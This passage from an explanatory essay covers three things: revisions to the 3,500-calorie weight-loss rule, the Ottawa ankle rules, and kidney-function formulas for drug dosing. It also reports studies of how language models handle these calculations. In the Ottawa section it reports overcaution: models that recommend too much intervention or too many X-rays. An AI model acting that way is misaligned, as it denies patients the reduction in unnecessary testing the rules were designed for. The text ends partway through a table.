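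Dieters also lose water in the first weeks. The body stores about 500 grams of a carbohydrate called glycogen, along with 2.7 grams of water per gram, and loses some of both early in a diet. *Weight Management for Athletes and Active Individuals* describes a study in which overweight people ate 25 percent less than before. In the first four weeks they lost a pound for about every 2,200 calories of deficit, and by six months the figure was close to 3,500. At the early rate, a dieter with a deficit of 500 calories a day loses about six pounds in four weeks instead of the four the rule predicts, and may come to trust the rule shortly before it starts to fail.

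### A lighter body burns less

The 3,500-calorie rule's serious mistake is to assume that a cut in eating produces a constant deficit. A smaller body needs less energy to maintain itself and move around, so the same meals leave a smaller deficit each month. Because the rule ignores this, it predicts that eating 500 fewer calories a day removes 52 pounds in one year and 156 in three, and that a 200-pound person would weigh nothing in less than four years.

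*Quantification of the effect of energy imbalance on bodyweight* (2011), by Kevin Hall of the NIH and colleagues, presents a model that includes this effect. Hall, Sacks and Chandramohan (2011), in *Dynamic Mathematical Model of Body Weight Change in Adults*, give its equations. The model starts from the fact that the body's energy stores change by what a person eats minus what they burn. It divides each change between fat and lean tissue, depending on how much fat the person has. It then recalculates how much the person burns. After the first few weeks, when glycogen and water have settled, the equations reduce to approximately

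E × pounds lost per day = 0.76 × daily cut − b × pounds lost so far.

E is the energy in a pound of lost weight, and b is how much less energy the person burns each day for every pound lost. The factor is 0.76 because the body soon offsets 24 percent of any cut, 10 percent by digesting less food and 14 percent through a general slowing of energy use beyond what the lost weight explains.

For a sedentary person with 66 pounds of body fat, E is about 3,480 calories, close to Wishnofsky's 3,500. The new term, b, is about 6.9 calories a day for each pound lost. If this person eats 500 calories a day less, the body soon offsets 120 of them, leaving a deficit of 380. After 20 pounds the deficit has shrunk to about 240. After 380 / 6.9 = 55 pounds it is zero, and the person's weight stays there as long as they keep to the diet. Half of the loss takes E/b × 0.69 days, or nearly a year.

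The table gives the equation's results for three sedentary people who all make this cut.

| Body fat at the start | Energy per pound lost | Loss after 1 year | After 3 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 pounds | 3,190 calories | 29 pounds | 46 pounds | 50 pounds |
| 66 pounds | 3,480 calories | 28 pounds | 49 pounds | 55 pounds |
| 88 pounds | 3,650 calories | 28 pounds | 50 pounds | 59 pounds |
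| Old rule, anyone | 3,500 calories | 52 pounds | 156 pounds | no limit |

Body fat makes almost no difference in the first year and a modest one later. Physical activity matters about as much. If the person in the second row used 50% more energy moving around, the same cut would eventually lead to a loss of about 45 pounds instead of 55, because each pound lost would reduce their energy use by more. The equation is only approximate for losses this large, since it holds E and b fixed while the person's body changes.

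### A better rule from the same calculation

Hall's team also turned the model into a rule of thumb. Australian Food News' *New obesity research revises the weight loss assumptions* quotes it from their paper: "10 kcal per day per pound of weight change", with about half of the change in one year and 95 percent in three. A lasting cut of 500 calories a day then leads to a loss of 50 pounds, 25 of them in the first year. (The team evidently rounded these milestones. A loss that covers half the remaining distance every year would be 88 percent complete after three.)

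The new rule is as easy to use as the old one. It also makes old forecasts easy to correct, because the 3,500-calorie rule's prediction for one year, 52 pounds, is close to the new rule's prediction for the total eventual loss. The correction matters for public policy too. Lusk (2012), in *Does 1 lb = 3500kcal?*, quotes an estimate that a 20 percent tax on soda would cut adults' intake by 34 to 47 calories a day. The old rule predicts that this would take off 1.6 kilograms in the first year and 16 in ten years, while the new rule predicts that the total loss would never exceed about 2 kilograms.

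The new rule also has a reference case. Medical Xpress (2011) describes the rule as a method for the average overweight adult, with a body mass index between 25 and 29.9. For other adults, the NIH has put the full calculation online as a free calculator, the Body Weight Planner. NIDDK's *Research Behind the Body Weight Planner*, a page from the NIH institute where Hall did this work, limits the calculator to adults who are not pregnant or breastfeeding.

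Lusk also quotes a consensus statement from two nutrition organisations that adopts the new rule. Yet the old one is still in use. Diana Thomas, a mathematician who works on competing models, told Today's Dietitian that a simple rule of thumb is "easy to propagate". Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, since the new rule is just as simple. The old one had a head start of more than fifty years, and it predicts twice as much weight loss.

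### Predicted and actual weight loss

Hall and colleagues tested their model against feeding studies that they had not used to build it, including a 1962 study of people with obesity on controlled diets, a six-month trial of calorie restriction in overweight people, and a 1974 study of prolonged starvation. Sheridan (2012) reports in *Everything you know about dieting is wrong* that these tests involved small numbers of people. In the same article, Hall estimates that the old rule predicts twice the true loss after a year and is even less accurate after that. Rachel Thomas gives the example of a 100-kilogram man who cuts his usual intake by slightly less than 500 calories a day. The old rule predicts that he will lose 22 kilograms in the first year. The model predicts about half that, and a total loss of 25 kilograms eventually.

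Thomas, Martin and colleagues (2013), in *Can a Weight Loss of One Pound a Week be Achieved …?*, tested the 3,500-calorie rule against seven experiments and found that it failed. In some experiments, participants were confined and constantly supervised, and in the others, researchers measured food intake objectively. Cheating or misremembered meals therefore can't explain the failure. The team warns against using the rule even as a convenient estimate.

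The longest test of Hall's model used CALERIE, a two-year trial of calorie restriction. Guo, Brager and Hall (2018), in *Simulating long-term human weight-loss dynamics in response to calorie restriction*, entered the participants' starting data and measured intake into two online calculators without adjusting either. The average error of Hall's Body Weight Planner was about half a kilogram. The Pennington Biomedical Research Center's calculator underestimated weight loss by 3.8 kilograms, mainly because it used a number that overstated how much less dieters move around. Hall was testing his own calculator against a rival, though with settings he had already published.

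Both calculators were much less accurate for individuals than for the group. Guo and colleagues found that uncertainty about what each person had actually eaten was a major reason, even in a carefully run trial. *A numerical and analytical evaluation of the consistency of the energy balance* (2026) raises a stronger objection. In data from a tightly controlled feeding study by Hall's group, a person's measured energy imbalance poorly predicted their weight change. Over short periods, shifts in body water may well hide fat loss, so this finding counts more against forecasting next week's weight than against the yearly averages.

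### What the dieter doesn't know

At home, people know much less about their intake than the researchers did. In NIDDK's *NIH Body Weight Planner*, a video for health professionals, Hall says that people often discount the calories in drinks and underestimate their portions. Estimates that language models make from photographs can also be far off. In *Performance Evaluation of 3 Large Language Models for Nutritional Content Estimation*, ChatGPT's and Claude's estimates of the energy in photographed food were off by an average of 36 percent, and Gemini's by 64 percent.

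How much a person burns is uncertain too. Hall's model estimates resting energy use from a standard formula and multiplies it by 1.5 to get a sedentary person's total. For someone with a resting rate of 1,700 calories a day, the total is 2,550. If the true multiple is 1.6, the person burns 170 calories a day more, and a diet of 2,000 calories a day will eventually take off about 17 pounds more than predicted.

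This input error is no reason to go back to the old 3,500-calorie rule, which needs the same uncertain deficit as the calculation. By contrast, the 4 percent rule lets a retiree avoid guessing a rate of return, and 100 minus age lets a saver avoid estimating their own risk aversion. A mistake of 100 calories a day changes the new rule's forecast by 10 pounds in total and the old rule's by 10 pounds every year.

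Neither rule predicts whether people will keep to the diet. Many dieters stop losing weight after about six months, although Hall's model predicts that slow loss should continue for years. *Effect of dietary adherence on the body weight plateau* (2014), by Diana Thomas and colleagues, models this plateau with dieters who keep to their plan only some of the time. Hunger is a likely cause of such lapses. In *Why is it So Hard to Lose Weight and Keep it off?*, Hall estimates that appetite rises by about 95 calories a day for each kilogram lost. By the new rule, energy use falls by only about 24 calories a day per kilogram, so the rise in appetite is roughly four times as large. A forecast of 25 pounds lost in the first year therefore assumes that the person keeps up the full cut, and many people will lose less.

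### Language models and calories

No published study appears to test whether language models repeat the 3,500-calorie rule when people ask how much weight they will lose. The closest evidence is about simpler food calculations.

In *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights* (2026), Riccio, Maturo and Brezeanu asked seven language models for the calories in 168 foods, stating the exact weight each time, from a quarter of a typical serving to four times as much. The correct answer is the food's calories per gram multiplied by its weight, so doubling the weight should raise the answer by 100 percent. The middle columns of the table give the average estimate as a multiple of the correct value.

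| Language model | Quarter serving | Typical serving | Four servings | Rise when the weight doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 97% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 94% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 1.47 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.68 | 1.04 | 0.77 | 62% |
| Phi-4 | 1.83 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.30 | 1.03 | 0.66 | 46% |

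The last four were accurate for a typical serving and badly wrong for the others, although they gave reasonable figures when asked directly for the calories in 100 grams. Riccio and colleagues also examined the probabilities these language models gave to each possible answer. Most of the time, the middle of the range lay between the calories in a serving the model would have chosen itself and the correctly multiplied figure. The answer was thus a blend of repeating and calculating, which a user could not have known from reading it.

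How the question was asked made a large difference. Given a plain one-line question instead of a food-logging app's detailed instructions, Qwen raised its answer by only 62 percent when the weight doubled. Asking the four weakest language models to reason step by step brought three of them close to correct scaling. Asking separately for the calories per 100 grams and letting ordinary software do the multiplication also worked. The study covered only models that anyone can download, most of them small, and the leading commercial ones may do better.

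Commercial chatbots have had trouble with whole diets. For *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), Dobrowolski asked free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in May 2026 for 35-day meal plans of 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 calories a day for healthy people of normal weight. The plans fell short by 284 to 546 calories a day on average, and only about a quarter of the 315 daily menus came within 10 percent of the target. By the 10-calorie rule, which is only a rough guide for people of normal weight, anyone who followed such a plan exactly would eventually lose 28 to 55 pounds without meaning to.

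Some plans also change too little when the user's facts change. *Dietary guidance for pregnant women using DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-4.0* compares meal plans with energy needs calculated from a formula. A very active woman needs 788 more calories a day than a mildly active one, but ChatGPT's plans added 195 in early pregnancy, 598 in the second trimester and 670 in the third. In *ChatGPT‐4o for Weight Management*, the diets varied little even though the researchers supplied each person's body mass index and activity level.

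## The Ottawa ankle rules and the record of tested decision rules

Unlike the 220 − age formula and the 3,500-calorie rule, which spread for decades before anyone properly tested them on new people, the Ottawa ankle rules were tested before they spread. They are a decision rule, a short checklist that doctors use to decide whether to do something, in this case whether to X-ray an injured ankle or foot. Around 1990, emergency departments X-rayed nearly everyone with such an injury, although few had a fracture. Ian Stiell, an emergency physician in Ottawa, and his colleagues wanted to identify the patients who could safely skip the X-ray.

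### From 32 findings to five

The rules cover the malleoli (the bony knobs on either side of the ankle) and the midfoot. A patient needs an X-ray only if they have pain in one of these areas and at least one of the findings listed under that area.

| | Ankle X-ray | Foot X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Around either malleolus | In the midfoot |
| Tender bone, outer side | Tip of the outer malleolus, or the back edge of the lowest 6 cm of the fibula | Base of the fifth metatarsal, the bump halfway along the outer edge of the foot |
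| Tender bone, inner side | Tip of the inner malleolus, or the back edge of the lowest 6 cm of the tibia | Navicular, on the inner side of the midfoot |
| Walking | Unable to take four steps, both right after the injury and in the emergency department | The same |

A limp counts as walking if the patient can put weight on each foot twice.

For the first version of the rules, published in 1992, doctors at two Ottawa hospitals examined 750 adults and recorded 32 findings for each. Stiell's team then looked for the shortest combination of findings that would have caught every important fracture, and found one that caught all 70 ankle fractures and all 32 midfoot fractures. It also required an ankle X-ray for anyone aged 55 or over with pain near the malleoli.

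A checklist fitted to one group of patients will look good in that group, so the team tested it on 1,032 new patients, and it missed one of 49 midfoot fractures. They then dropped the age criterion and one of the foot bones, and added the walking test to the foot rule. In a further 453 patients, the refined version caught all 50 ankle fractures and all 19 midfoot fractures. With only 50 ankle fractures, the true share caught could still have been as low as 93 percent, so the later tests by other people matter.

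The team did not count bone chips of 3 millimetres or less as important, because doctors treat them like sprains. A patient with a negative result may therefore have a tiny fracture that the rules were not meant to find.

### A thousand injured ankles

Sensitivity is the share of people with a fracture who test positive, which here means the rules call for an X-ray. Specificity is the share of people without a fracture who test negative. Because a missed fracture does more harm than an unnecessary X-ray, Stiell's team aimed for a sensitivity near 100 percent and accepted a low specificity, a kind of safety margin that the heart-rate rule lacks.

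Bachmann, Kolb and colleagues (2003), in *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle*, pooled 27 studies of 15,581 patients. Only 47 of them, or 0.3 percent, had a fracture despite a negative result. The share of fractures missed is higher, because most of the patients had no fracture. If 15 percent had one, which is about the usual rate, the rules missed 2 percent of the fractures.

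In *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures*, Gomes, Chau and colleagues (2022) pooled 15 studies of adults and quoted the adult figures from two earlier reviews. The table applies all three sets of figures to 1,000 injured ankles, 150 of them fractured.

| Review | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fractures found | Fractures missed | People spared an X-ray | Chance of fracture if spared |
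|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and colleagues, 2003 | 97.3% | 36.6% | 146 | 4 | 315 | 1.3% |
| Beckenkamp and colleagues, 2017 | 99.4% | 32.3% | 149 | 1 | 275 | 0.3% |
| Gomes and colleagues, 2022 | 91% | 25% | 136 | 14 | 226 | 6% |

A few unusual studies explain most of the low figures in the last row. Three account for 116 of the 130 missed fractures, and without them the sensitivity is 98.6 percent. Gomes and colleagues trace the low sensitivity to a study that used modified criteria, one confined to soldiers, and an audit of referral forms that may have left out some of the patients' symptoms. The low specificity comes largely from a single review of old records, and excluding it raises the specificity from 25 to 37 percent.

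A positive result raises the chance of a fracture only slightly, from 15 percent before the examination to 21 percent. By the 2003 figures, 685 of the 1,000 people get an X-ray, and 146 of those have a fracture. A language model would be misusing the rules if it answered that a user's ankle was probably broken because a bone was tender, since the rules are meant to rule out fractures.

Specificity also varies widely, from 10 to 79 percent in the studies that Bachmann and colleagues collected. They suspect the cause is differences in how doctors press on the bone and how readily patients express pain. A checklist does not remove such input errors. Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani tested the rules independently on 200 patients in Tehran in *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran* (2006). The rules caught all 37 fractures, with a specificity of 40.5 percent.

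### Fewer X-rays

An accurate rule helps only if doctors use it, so the team also measured what happened when hospitals adopted theirs. *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994) reports that ankle X-rays fell by 28 percent at a hospital that introduced the rules and rose at a comparison hospital.

Stiell, Wells and colleagues (1995) reported a larger trial, with 12,777 patients at eight Canadian hospitals, in *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography*. They gave the doctors a one-hour lecture, pocket cards and posters. The share of patients who had an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8 to 60.9 percent. Among patients without a fracture, those who had no X-ray spent 54 minutes in the emergency department and their care cost $70, compared with 87 minutes and $162 for those who had one. The trial had no comparison hospitals, but a drop at all eight is hard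 to attribute to chance.

The researchers also telephoned patients after ten days. Of 1,301 who had gone without an X-ray, seven turned out to have a fracture. The doctor had applied the rules correctly in only one of those cases. All seven patients healed without lasting effects.

The number of X-rays the rules save depends on how often doctors ordered them before. According to WikEM's *EBQ:Ottawa Ankle Rule Study*, the rules would have increased X-rays at one of two centres that tried them on children. Doctors also use the rules less often without reminders. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians’ use of five validated imaging decision rules* describes a trial in Boston in which a pop-up reminder raised use of the ankle rules from 62 to 93 percent.

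### Formulas against experts

Researchers were comparing simple rules with expert judgement long before the ankle rules. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and a statistical formula had predicted the same thing, such as who would do well in training or break parole. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one.

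William Grove and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2000 with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. They were clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were clearly better in 6 to 16 percent. The rest were close to ties. Experience did not help the experts much, and they did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. The average advantage is modest, but a formula is also much cheaper than an expert, so it is usually worth using even when the two tie.

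In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, showed how crude the formula can be. He put the facts about a person on the same scale and added them up with equal weight. The table shows the correlation between several kinds of prediction and the outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

| What they predicted | Human judges | Formula copying the judges | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights, on new cases |
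|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The third column shows the effect of consistency alone. Researchers fitted a formula to the judges' own answers, so it uses the facts roughly as the judges did, but in the same way every time. People answer the same case differently depending on their mood and the case they saw just before. Removing that variation was enough for the formula to beat the judges in every row.

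The difference between the third and fourth columns comes from sensible weights. The judges gave too much weight to some facts and too little to others, and weighting them all equally worked better. People still needed expertise to choose the facts and to know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

The people who develop a rule also get feedback that a working doctor lacks. A doctor who sends a patient home without an X-ray seldom learns whether the ankle was broken. Stiell's team found out by telephoning patients, and changed the rules when they missed a fracture.

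Before the rules existed, doctors found nearly all broken ankles by X-raying almost everyone. The rules let them find about as many with a quarter fewer ankle X-rays.

### The professor with a broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the standard objection. If a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg, nobody sensible would stick with the formula. It left out broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data, but a broken leg would keep him at home.

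The objection is right in principle, but people find exceptions too often. Every patient is unusual in some way, and it is easy to invent a reason why that matters. In a 1989 review for *Science*, Dawes, Meehl and David Faust describe a test by Leli and Filskov on diagnosing progressive brain disease. A rule classified 83 percent of new cases correctly, while experienced clinicians using the same data classified 58 percent correctly. When the clinicians could see the rule's answer and override it, they reached 75 percent. Their overrides therefore caused a net loss of eight correct answers per 100 patients, compared with following the rule every time.

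The ankle trial gives a more favourable picture. Doctors ordered X-rays that the rules did not call for in 4.9 percent of cases. That is between 250 and 320 patients, depending on whether the percentage covers everyone or only those with a completed form. Stiell and colleagues report that these X-rays revealed six fractures, mostly in patients X-rayed because the ankle was grossly swollen. About one override in 40 or 50 therefore found a fracture, compared with one later fracture in every 186 patients who went without an X-ray. The doctors were picking out patients at higher risk. Most overrides were mistaken, but a mistaken one led only to an unnecessary X-ray. Overriding the rules in the other direction, by sending home someone who cannot walk, would be far more dangerous.

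A better way to handle broken-leg exceptions is to list them in advance. Stiell and colleagues warn that the rules may be unreliable for patients who are confused or drunk, have another painful injury, have reduced feeling in their legs, or do not share a language with the doctor. They also list severe swelling, which can prevent the doctor from feeling the bone. The rules depend on the doctor pressing on the right spot and the patient feeling and reporting any pain, and each of these exceptions can interfere with that. This makes it easy to recognise a new exception of the same type, such as a diabetic whose feet are numb. Playing football is not an exception, because footballers feel pain like anyone else.

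The list also includes a precaution for exceptions that nobody anticipated. Patients should come back if they are still in as much pain, or walking no better, after five to seven days, whether or not they had an X-ray.

### When a few facts are enough

Gigerenzer, who made the 500-year figure for portfolios famous, has spent much of his career studying when simple rules should outperform complex ones. In a 1999 study, he, Jean Czerlinski and Daniel Goldstein compared methods on 20 prediction problems, such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. One method, "take the best", checks facts in order of reliability and stops at the first that favours one option. On average, it used 2.4 facts, while a standard regression used all 7.7 available. The regression did better on the data it was fitted to, with 77 percent correct against 75, but on new data take the best got 71 percent correct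 and the regression 68.

Like equal shares in a portfolio, the simple rule has more bias but less variance, because it estimates fewer numbers from a small sample. Gigerenzer expects a few facts to be enough when data are scarce, when the facts overlap so that a fifth fact adds little to the first four, or when one fact outweighs all the others combined.

When these conditions don't hold, a fuller calculation should do better. The first row of Dawes's table is probably such a case. The data covered 861 patients, enough to estimate the weights well, and the best-fitting formula clearly outperformed equal weights.

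The ankle rules meet Gigerenzer's conditions fairly well. A fracture that matters usually hurts at the bone or prevents walking, so most of the other findings Stiell's team recorded add little. Missing a fracture is also harmful enough that a single positive finding justifies an X-ray whatever the others show, so how the findings are weighted hardly matters.

### Whether language models ask for the missing findings

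Suppose a user writes that they twisted an ankle yesterday, that it hurts on the outside, and that they can hobble around. Repeating the Ottawa ankle rules doesn't yet settle whether they need an X-ray, because nobody has pressed on the bones. One can treat the rules as a score that gives one point for each of the three findings in the table and calls for an X-ray at one point or more. The walking test gives zero, and the two tender spots could add anything from zero to two points, so the score doesn't yet show whether an X-ray is needed. If the user had been unable to take four steps both right after the injury and now, the score would already be at least one, and further questions could not change the answer.

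*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on this distinction, using 16 other medical scores. When every finding was supplied, the models were right at least 93 percent of the time. When a missing finding could change the result, the correct answer was "unable to determine". With a plain question, the models gave that answer in only 11 percent (GPT-5.2) to 64 percent (Llama 4 Maverick) of cases. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped, but 125 errors remained. In 102 of those, the model filled in a plausible value, typically by treating an unmentioned finding as absent. For the user with the twisted ankle, that would mean assuming there was no tenderness and advising against an X-ray.

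More reasoning largely corrects this problem in the strongest systems. In a follow-up study, *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) showed language models two incomplete cases and asked which one already had enough information. GPT-5.5 chose wrongly 34 percent of the time without reasoning and 2 percent at its highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate fell from 43 to 13 percent. The researchers then added a relevant fact to the unsettled case that still left it unsettled. With full reasoning, errors rose from 2 to 5 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 13 to 23 percent for Opus. A user who describes an injury in detail may therefore be more likely to get a premature answer than one who writes a single line.

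A conversation with a language model can fill in missing facts. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 notes on 1,200 invented emergency patients, a list of the facts that each score needs, and a simulated clinician to question. Claude put 99.6 percent of patients in the right category with about one question per patient, although 9.5 percent of its questions could not have changed the result. When the clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or none, accuracy fell to 83.5 percent, and Claude answered too early in 2.7 percent of cases. In a second method, a small language model only read the notes, while ordinary code kept track of the scores still possible. This method reached 87 percent accuracy with the unreliable clinician and never answered too early.

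People at home are more like the unreliable clinician. They may not know where the fibula is or how hard to press, and they won't list the information the language model needs. A model that answers well in that test might still do badly with them, but it could at least describe the spots to press one at a time and treat "I'm not sure" as a reason to get the ankle examined.

The default for missing findings matters most for a rule like this one, which is safe because it catches nearly every fracture. Vera Zúñiga found that treating unknown findings as normal put 8.5 percent of patients in too low a risk category. *CDR-Agent* (Xiang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with the same default. GPT-4o extracts the findings from a doctor's note, and code applies the matching rules from a set of 15 for injuries. The system also checks each rule's exclusions, which a user quoting a rule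 from memory would probably skip. On real notes, it recommended a scan or X-ray for 68 percent of the patients who appeared to have had one, while GPT-4o alone did so for 94 percent. Xiang and colleagues describe this as conservative behaviour, and some of the scans may well have been unnecessary. But the ankle rules no longer have the sensitivity that Stiell's team measured when a system counts an unexamined bone as painless.

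Ordering too many tests is safer for the patient than ordering too few, but the rules were made to reduce unnecessary testing. Healio's *Overly cautious ChatGPT inaccurate at prescribing correct treatment* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to recommend too much intervention for emergency patients. Researchers appear not to have tested whether current language models override a decision rule when all the findings are known and none of its exclusions applies.

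## Kidney function, drug doses and language models as medical calculators

Many drug doses depend on how well the patient's kidneys work. Doctors estimate this by putting the patient's age, sex and a blood test result into a published formula, whereas the Ottawa ankle rules use a few yes-or-no findings. A language model that makes this estimate first has to pick a formula, because two respected ones can give very different numbers for the same patient.

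### Two estimates for one patient

Kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, so an ordinary dose can build up to a harmful level in someone whose kidneys filter slowly. Measuring filtration directly takes hours, so doctors usually infer it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that muscles release at a fairly steady rate and kidneys remove. A high level suggests slow filtering. But people with little muscle produce little creatinine, so a frail person can have poor kidney function and a normal creatinine level.

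Donald Cockcroft and Henry Gault published the older formula in 1976:

creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), × 0.85 for a woman.

Weight is in kilograms, creatinine is in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and the result is how many millilitres of blood the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. Cockcroft and Gault had data on 249 patients, nearly all of them men, and reduced the result by 15 percent for women.

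The newer formula dates from 2021 and comes from a research group called CKD-EPI:

filtration rate = 142 × min(creatinine/κ, 1)^α × max(creatinine/κ, 1)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age, × 1.012 for a woman.

Here κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. "Min" means the smaller of the two numbers in the bracket and "max" the larger, so α affects the result only when creatinine is below κ. The formula doesn't use weight.

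Take a woman of 82 who weighs 50 kilograms and has a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL. By Cockcroft–Gault, her clearance is

58 × 50 / (72 × 1.1) × 0.85 = 31 mL/min.

By CKD-EPI, her filtration rate is

142 × (1.1/0.7)^−1.2 × 0.9938^82 × 1.012 = 50 mL/min per 1.73 m².

The difference can change her dose. Under the US label for the antibiotic levofloxacin, patients with a clearance of at least 50 take the usual 500 milligrams a day, while those between 20 and 49 take half that after the first dose.

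Part of the gap comes from the units. CKD-EPI gives the filtration rate a person would have if their body surface were 1.73 square metres, a conventional adult size. This makes large and small people easier to compare, which suits the formula's main purpose of detecting kidney disease and judging how advanced it is. But a drug dose depends on how much the patient's own kidneys clear. If the woman is 155 centimetres tall, her body surface is about 1.47 square metres, and her own filtration rate is 50 × 1.47 / 1.73, or about 43 mL/min. That alone would move her to the lower dose of levofloxacin.

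The remaining gap, from 43 to 31, comes mostly from how the formulas treat age. For someone whose weight and creatinine stay the same from age 40 to 82, Cockcroft–Gault lowers the estimate by 42 percent and CKD-EPI by 23 percent. CKD-EPI may well be closer to her true filtration rate. But drug companies long used Cockcroft–Gault when they studied patients with weak kidneys, so many labels base their cut-offs on it. A more accurate estimate can therefore lead to the wrong dose if the label's cut-offs are based on a different formula.

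Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, advised in 2019 that a filtration rate like CKD-EPI's is good enough for most drugs and most adults. It recommended Cockcroft–Gault for people of 75 or over, such as this woman, for those who are very thin or very heavy, and for certain drugs, including the newer blood thinners and drugs with a narrow margin between a useful and a harmful dose. In its 2024 guidance for drug companies, the US Food and Drug Administration allows modern filtration formulas but, for dosing, asks for the adjustment for body size to be undone, as in the calculation that gave 43.

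An instruction to use Cockcroft–Gault still leaves open which weight to use. Some versions replace the patient's weight with an "ideal" weight for their height when that is lower. For a woman of 155 centimetres, the ideal weight is 47.9 kilograms, which lowers her clearance from 31.1 to 29.8 mL/min, just below the cut-off of 30 for several drugs.

### Where a calculation can go wrong

To answer the woman's question, a language model has to choose a formula, recall it correctly, find the relevant facts in what she has written, convert the units and do the arithmetic. The table shows how a single mistake at each step changes her calculated clearance.

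| Step | Mistake | Result (mL/min) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 31 |
| Choosing | Uses CKD-EPI | 50 |
| Recalling | Leaves out the 0.85 for women | 37 |
| Extracting | Takes a creatinine of 0.8 from an old blood test | 43 |
| Converting | Enters her weight in pounds, as 110 | 68 |
| Converting | Enters a creatinine of 97 µmol/L as 97 mg/dL | 0.35 |
| Computing | Takes 82 from 140 and gets 68 | 36 |

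Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, list errors of all these types in language models' answers. The most extreme, a clearance of 0.35, is the least dangerous because it is clearly implausible for someone well enough to be at home typing questions. The other errors produce numbers as believable as the right one.

Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, gives a real example of faulty extraction. A note described a 51-year-old man of 49 kilograms whose creatinine was 1.0 at a clinic visit and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. GLM-4.7, a language model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, used the clinic value. That doubles his clearance, from 30 to 61 mL/min. (A doctor might trust neither figure, because both formulas assume that creatinine is steady, and his had just doubled.)

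### Scores on MedCalc-Bench, then and now

Most of the evidence on these steps comes from MedCalc-Bench, a test that Nikhil Khandekar and colleagues published in 2024. Each of its 1,047 questions contains a patient note and asks for a quantity, such as creatinine clearance by Cockcroft–Gault. The questions cover 55 formulas and scores. An answer from an equation counts as right if it is within 5 percent of the answer key, while a point-based score has to match exactly.

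*Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (Ming, Zhang and Wu, 2026) reprints the results of the original 2024 test. GPT-4, the strongest language model in that test, got 21 percent right when it had to answer at once, 38 percent when it reasoned step by step, and 51 percent when it also saw a worked example for the same formula. Because the example shows the formula, the improvement with the example was an early sign that recall was part of the difficulty.

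Later scores are much higher. The table includes results that Krohn-Grimberghe collected or measured, and newer ones from *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

| Language model | Help | Answer key | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | A worked example | Original | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Long reasoning and Python | Probably original | 61.3% |
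| DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Corrected | 34.8% |
| GLM-4.7 (275 questions) | The formula | Corrected | 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Python | Corrected | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with Qwen3-8B | Ready-made calculators | Corrected | 86.7% |

Language models still typically score low on MedCalc-Bench without a calculator. Those tested in *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) averaged 44 percent.

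Much of the rise from 61 to 86 percent between two Claude models released months apart is due to the answer key. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) graded the same answers from several leading language models against both the original key and one they had recomputed. Scores were 16 to 23 percentage points higher with the recomputed key.

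### Right answers from wrong formulas

A tolerance of 5 percent can also hide mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe a man with a blood sodium of 127 and a blood sugar of 527, high enough to make the sodium reading misleadingly low. The correct adjustment adds 0.024 × (527 − 100) and gives 137.2. A language model added 0.016 × 527 instead and got 135.4. It used the wrong coefficient and did not subtract 100, but the two errors partly cancelled, and the answer counted as correct under the benchmark's rules.

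To catch such cases, Wang and colleagues graded the formula, the extracted facts, the arithmetic and the final answer separately, and counted a question as correct only if all four were. They first removed 108 faulty questions, which left 940. GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7 to 43.6 percent. The grader, a language model called DeepSeek, agreed with medical experts on 90 percent of formulas but only 78 percent of extractions. The experts agreed with each other on 85 percent of extractions. The size of the fall is therefore approximate, but it is too large to be due to grading errors alone.

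The team then tested two remedies. One looked up the formula in a library and added it to the prompt. The other had the language model write a short Python program to do the arithmetic. The table shows how many errors Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, made on the 940 questions. One answer can contain several errors.

| Error | No help | Python only | Formula only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
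| Wrong or garbled formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
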